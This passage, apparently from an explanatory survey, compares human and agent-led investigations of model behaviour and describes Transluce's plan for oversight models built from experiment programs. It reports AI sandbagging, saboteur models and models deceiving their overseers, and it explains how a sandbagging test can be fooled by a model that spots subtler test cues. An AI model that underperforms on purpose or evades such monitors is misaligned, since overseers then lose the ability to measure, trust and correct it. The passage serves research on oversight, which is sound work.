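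Agents can notice things that nobody thought to look for, though people may also be better at this. In the pipeline that Karvonen and colleagues built to produce their test cases, a language model reads replies to ordinary prompts and flags anything unexpected. It found, for example, that a model converting code to MATLAB had replaced the user's data with a sine wave. A second agent then ran 5 to 15 experiments to find the cause, and a judge checked how well the experiments supported the explanation.

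This produced thousands of explanations without anyone having to suggest the behaviors in advance. But the language model flagged which behaviors were unexpected, and nobody measured how many strange replies it missed. The researchers consider many of the explanations partly wrong or incomplete, and trust only the measured effects of the edits.

Responsibility is a separate argument for human-led investigations, and it would apply even if agents were more accurate. Bowman said they would "try hard to block broad deployment" of the saboteurs, and a company can question the person who makes such a recommendation. But questioning that person helps little if they can't check the evidence, a problem METR often had with the Hugging Face transcripts.

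The strongest arguments against having people choose the hypotheses are speed and coverage. A full investigation by the pipeline costs about $1 to $2, while a researcher may spend an hour or two understanding one attribution graph. People could never examine thousands of behaviors if they chose every hypothesis themselves, but they can delegate some of the work. Bowman let an agent run the conversations and spent two hours on the most suspicious ones.

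Human investigators and agents can both be inconsistent. The three experts who marked failures in agent runs seldom all blamed the same step, and Taylor's team accused every harmless model. One agent found a hidden objective in 13 percent of runs. Agents have the advantage that researchers can rerun them, measure how much the answers vary, and test whether a change in method helps.

### Oversight that grows with computing power

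In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann explains that Transluce's founding idea is to keep pace with AI capabilities by training specialized oversight agents on very large amounts of safety-relevant data. Transluce hopes that oversight can then improve with more computing power and data, as language models have, without requiring proportionally more human experts.

Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* proposes turning each oversight question into a short Python program that experiments on the studied model. To test for sandbagging, for instance, a program writes 20 tasks of a given kind, gives each to the model with and without a warning that it is a safety test, and has a judge rate the replies from 0 to 10. The program then reports whether the average rating falls by more than 1.5 points when the warning is present.

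An oversight model would learn to work backwards from that result to the kinds of tasks that cause it:

p(s | gap > 1.5) ∝ p(s) · p(gap > 1.5 | s)

Here p(s) is how common kind s is among the training tasks. Transluce hopes to collect about 100,000 such programs with 10,000 inputs each, or roughly a trillion tokens. The person would ask a question in ordinary language, receive a program and an answer, and run the program to check the answer.

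Running code is attractive because it gives a definite result, so the training data doesn't depend on human labels. Transluce's claim that this data can never be wrong holds for what the program returned, but the program might not measure what the person meant. For example, a model that recognizes tests from subtler signs might do equally badly with and without the warning, so the gap would be close to zero even though the model was sandbagging. The judge can also make mistakes, and the choice of p(s) affects which problems the oversight model considers likely. Transluce acknowledges that an unnatural mix of inputs could lead to poor answers.

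A person would therefore still need to decide whether a program fairly tests the question. Schwettmann similarly suggests that human experts could review Docent's rubrics in sensitive areas.

Some critics worry more about the studied model, which might learn to deceive the overseer as it becomes more capable, especially if developers use the overseer's verdicts in training. Using the overseer only for audits would reduce this risk but make the overseer less useful. One reply is that a specialized overseer can be much smaller than the model it studies, and so less likely to develop goals of its own. This would reduce the risk that the overseer is dishonest, but not the risk that a more capable model deceives it.

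So far this is a plan with staged tests, starting with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and about 10,000 training examples per task. The first stage should show whether the oversight model gets better at finding prompts that produce a given behavior. A later stage would test whether training on many kinds of experiment improves performance on each one. The plan depends on that improvement to answer questions that nobody wrote a program for in advance.
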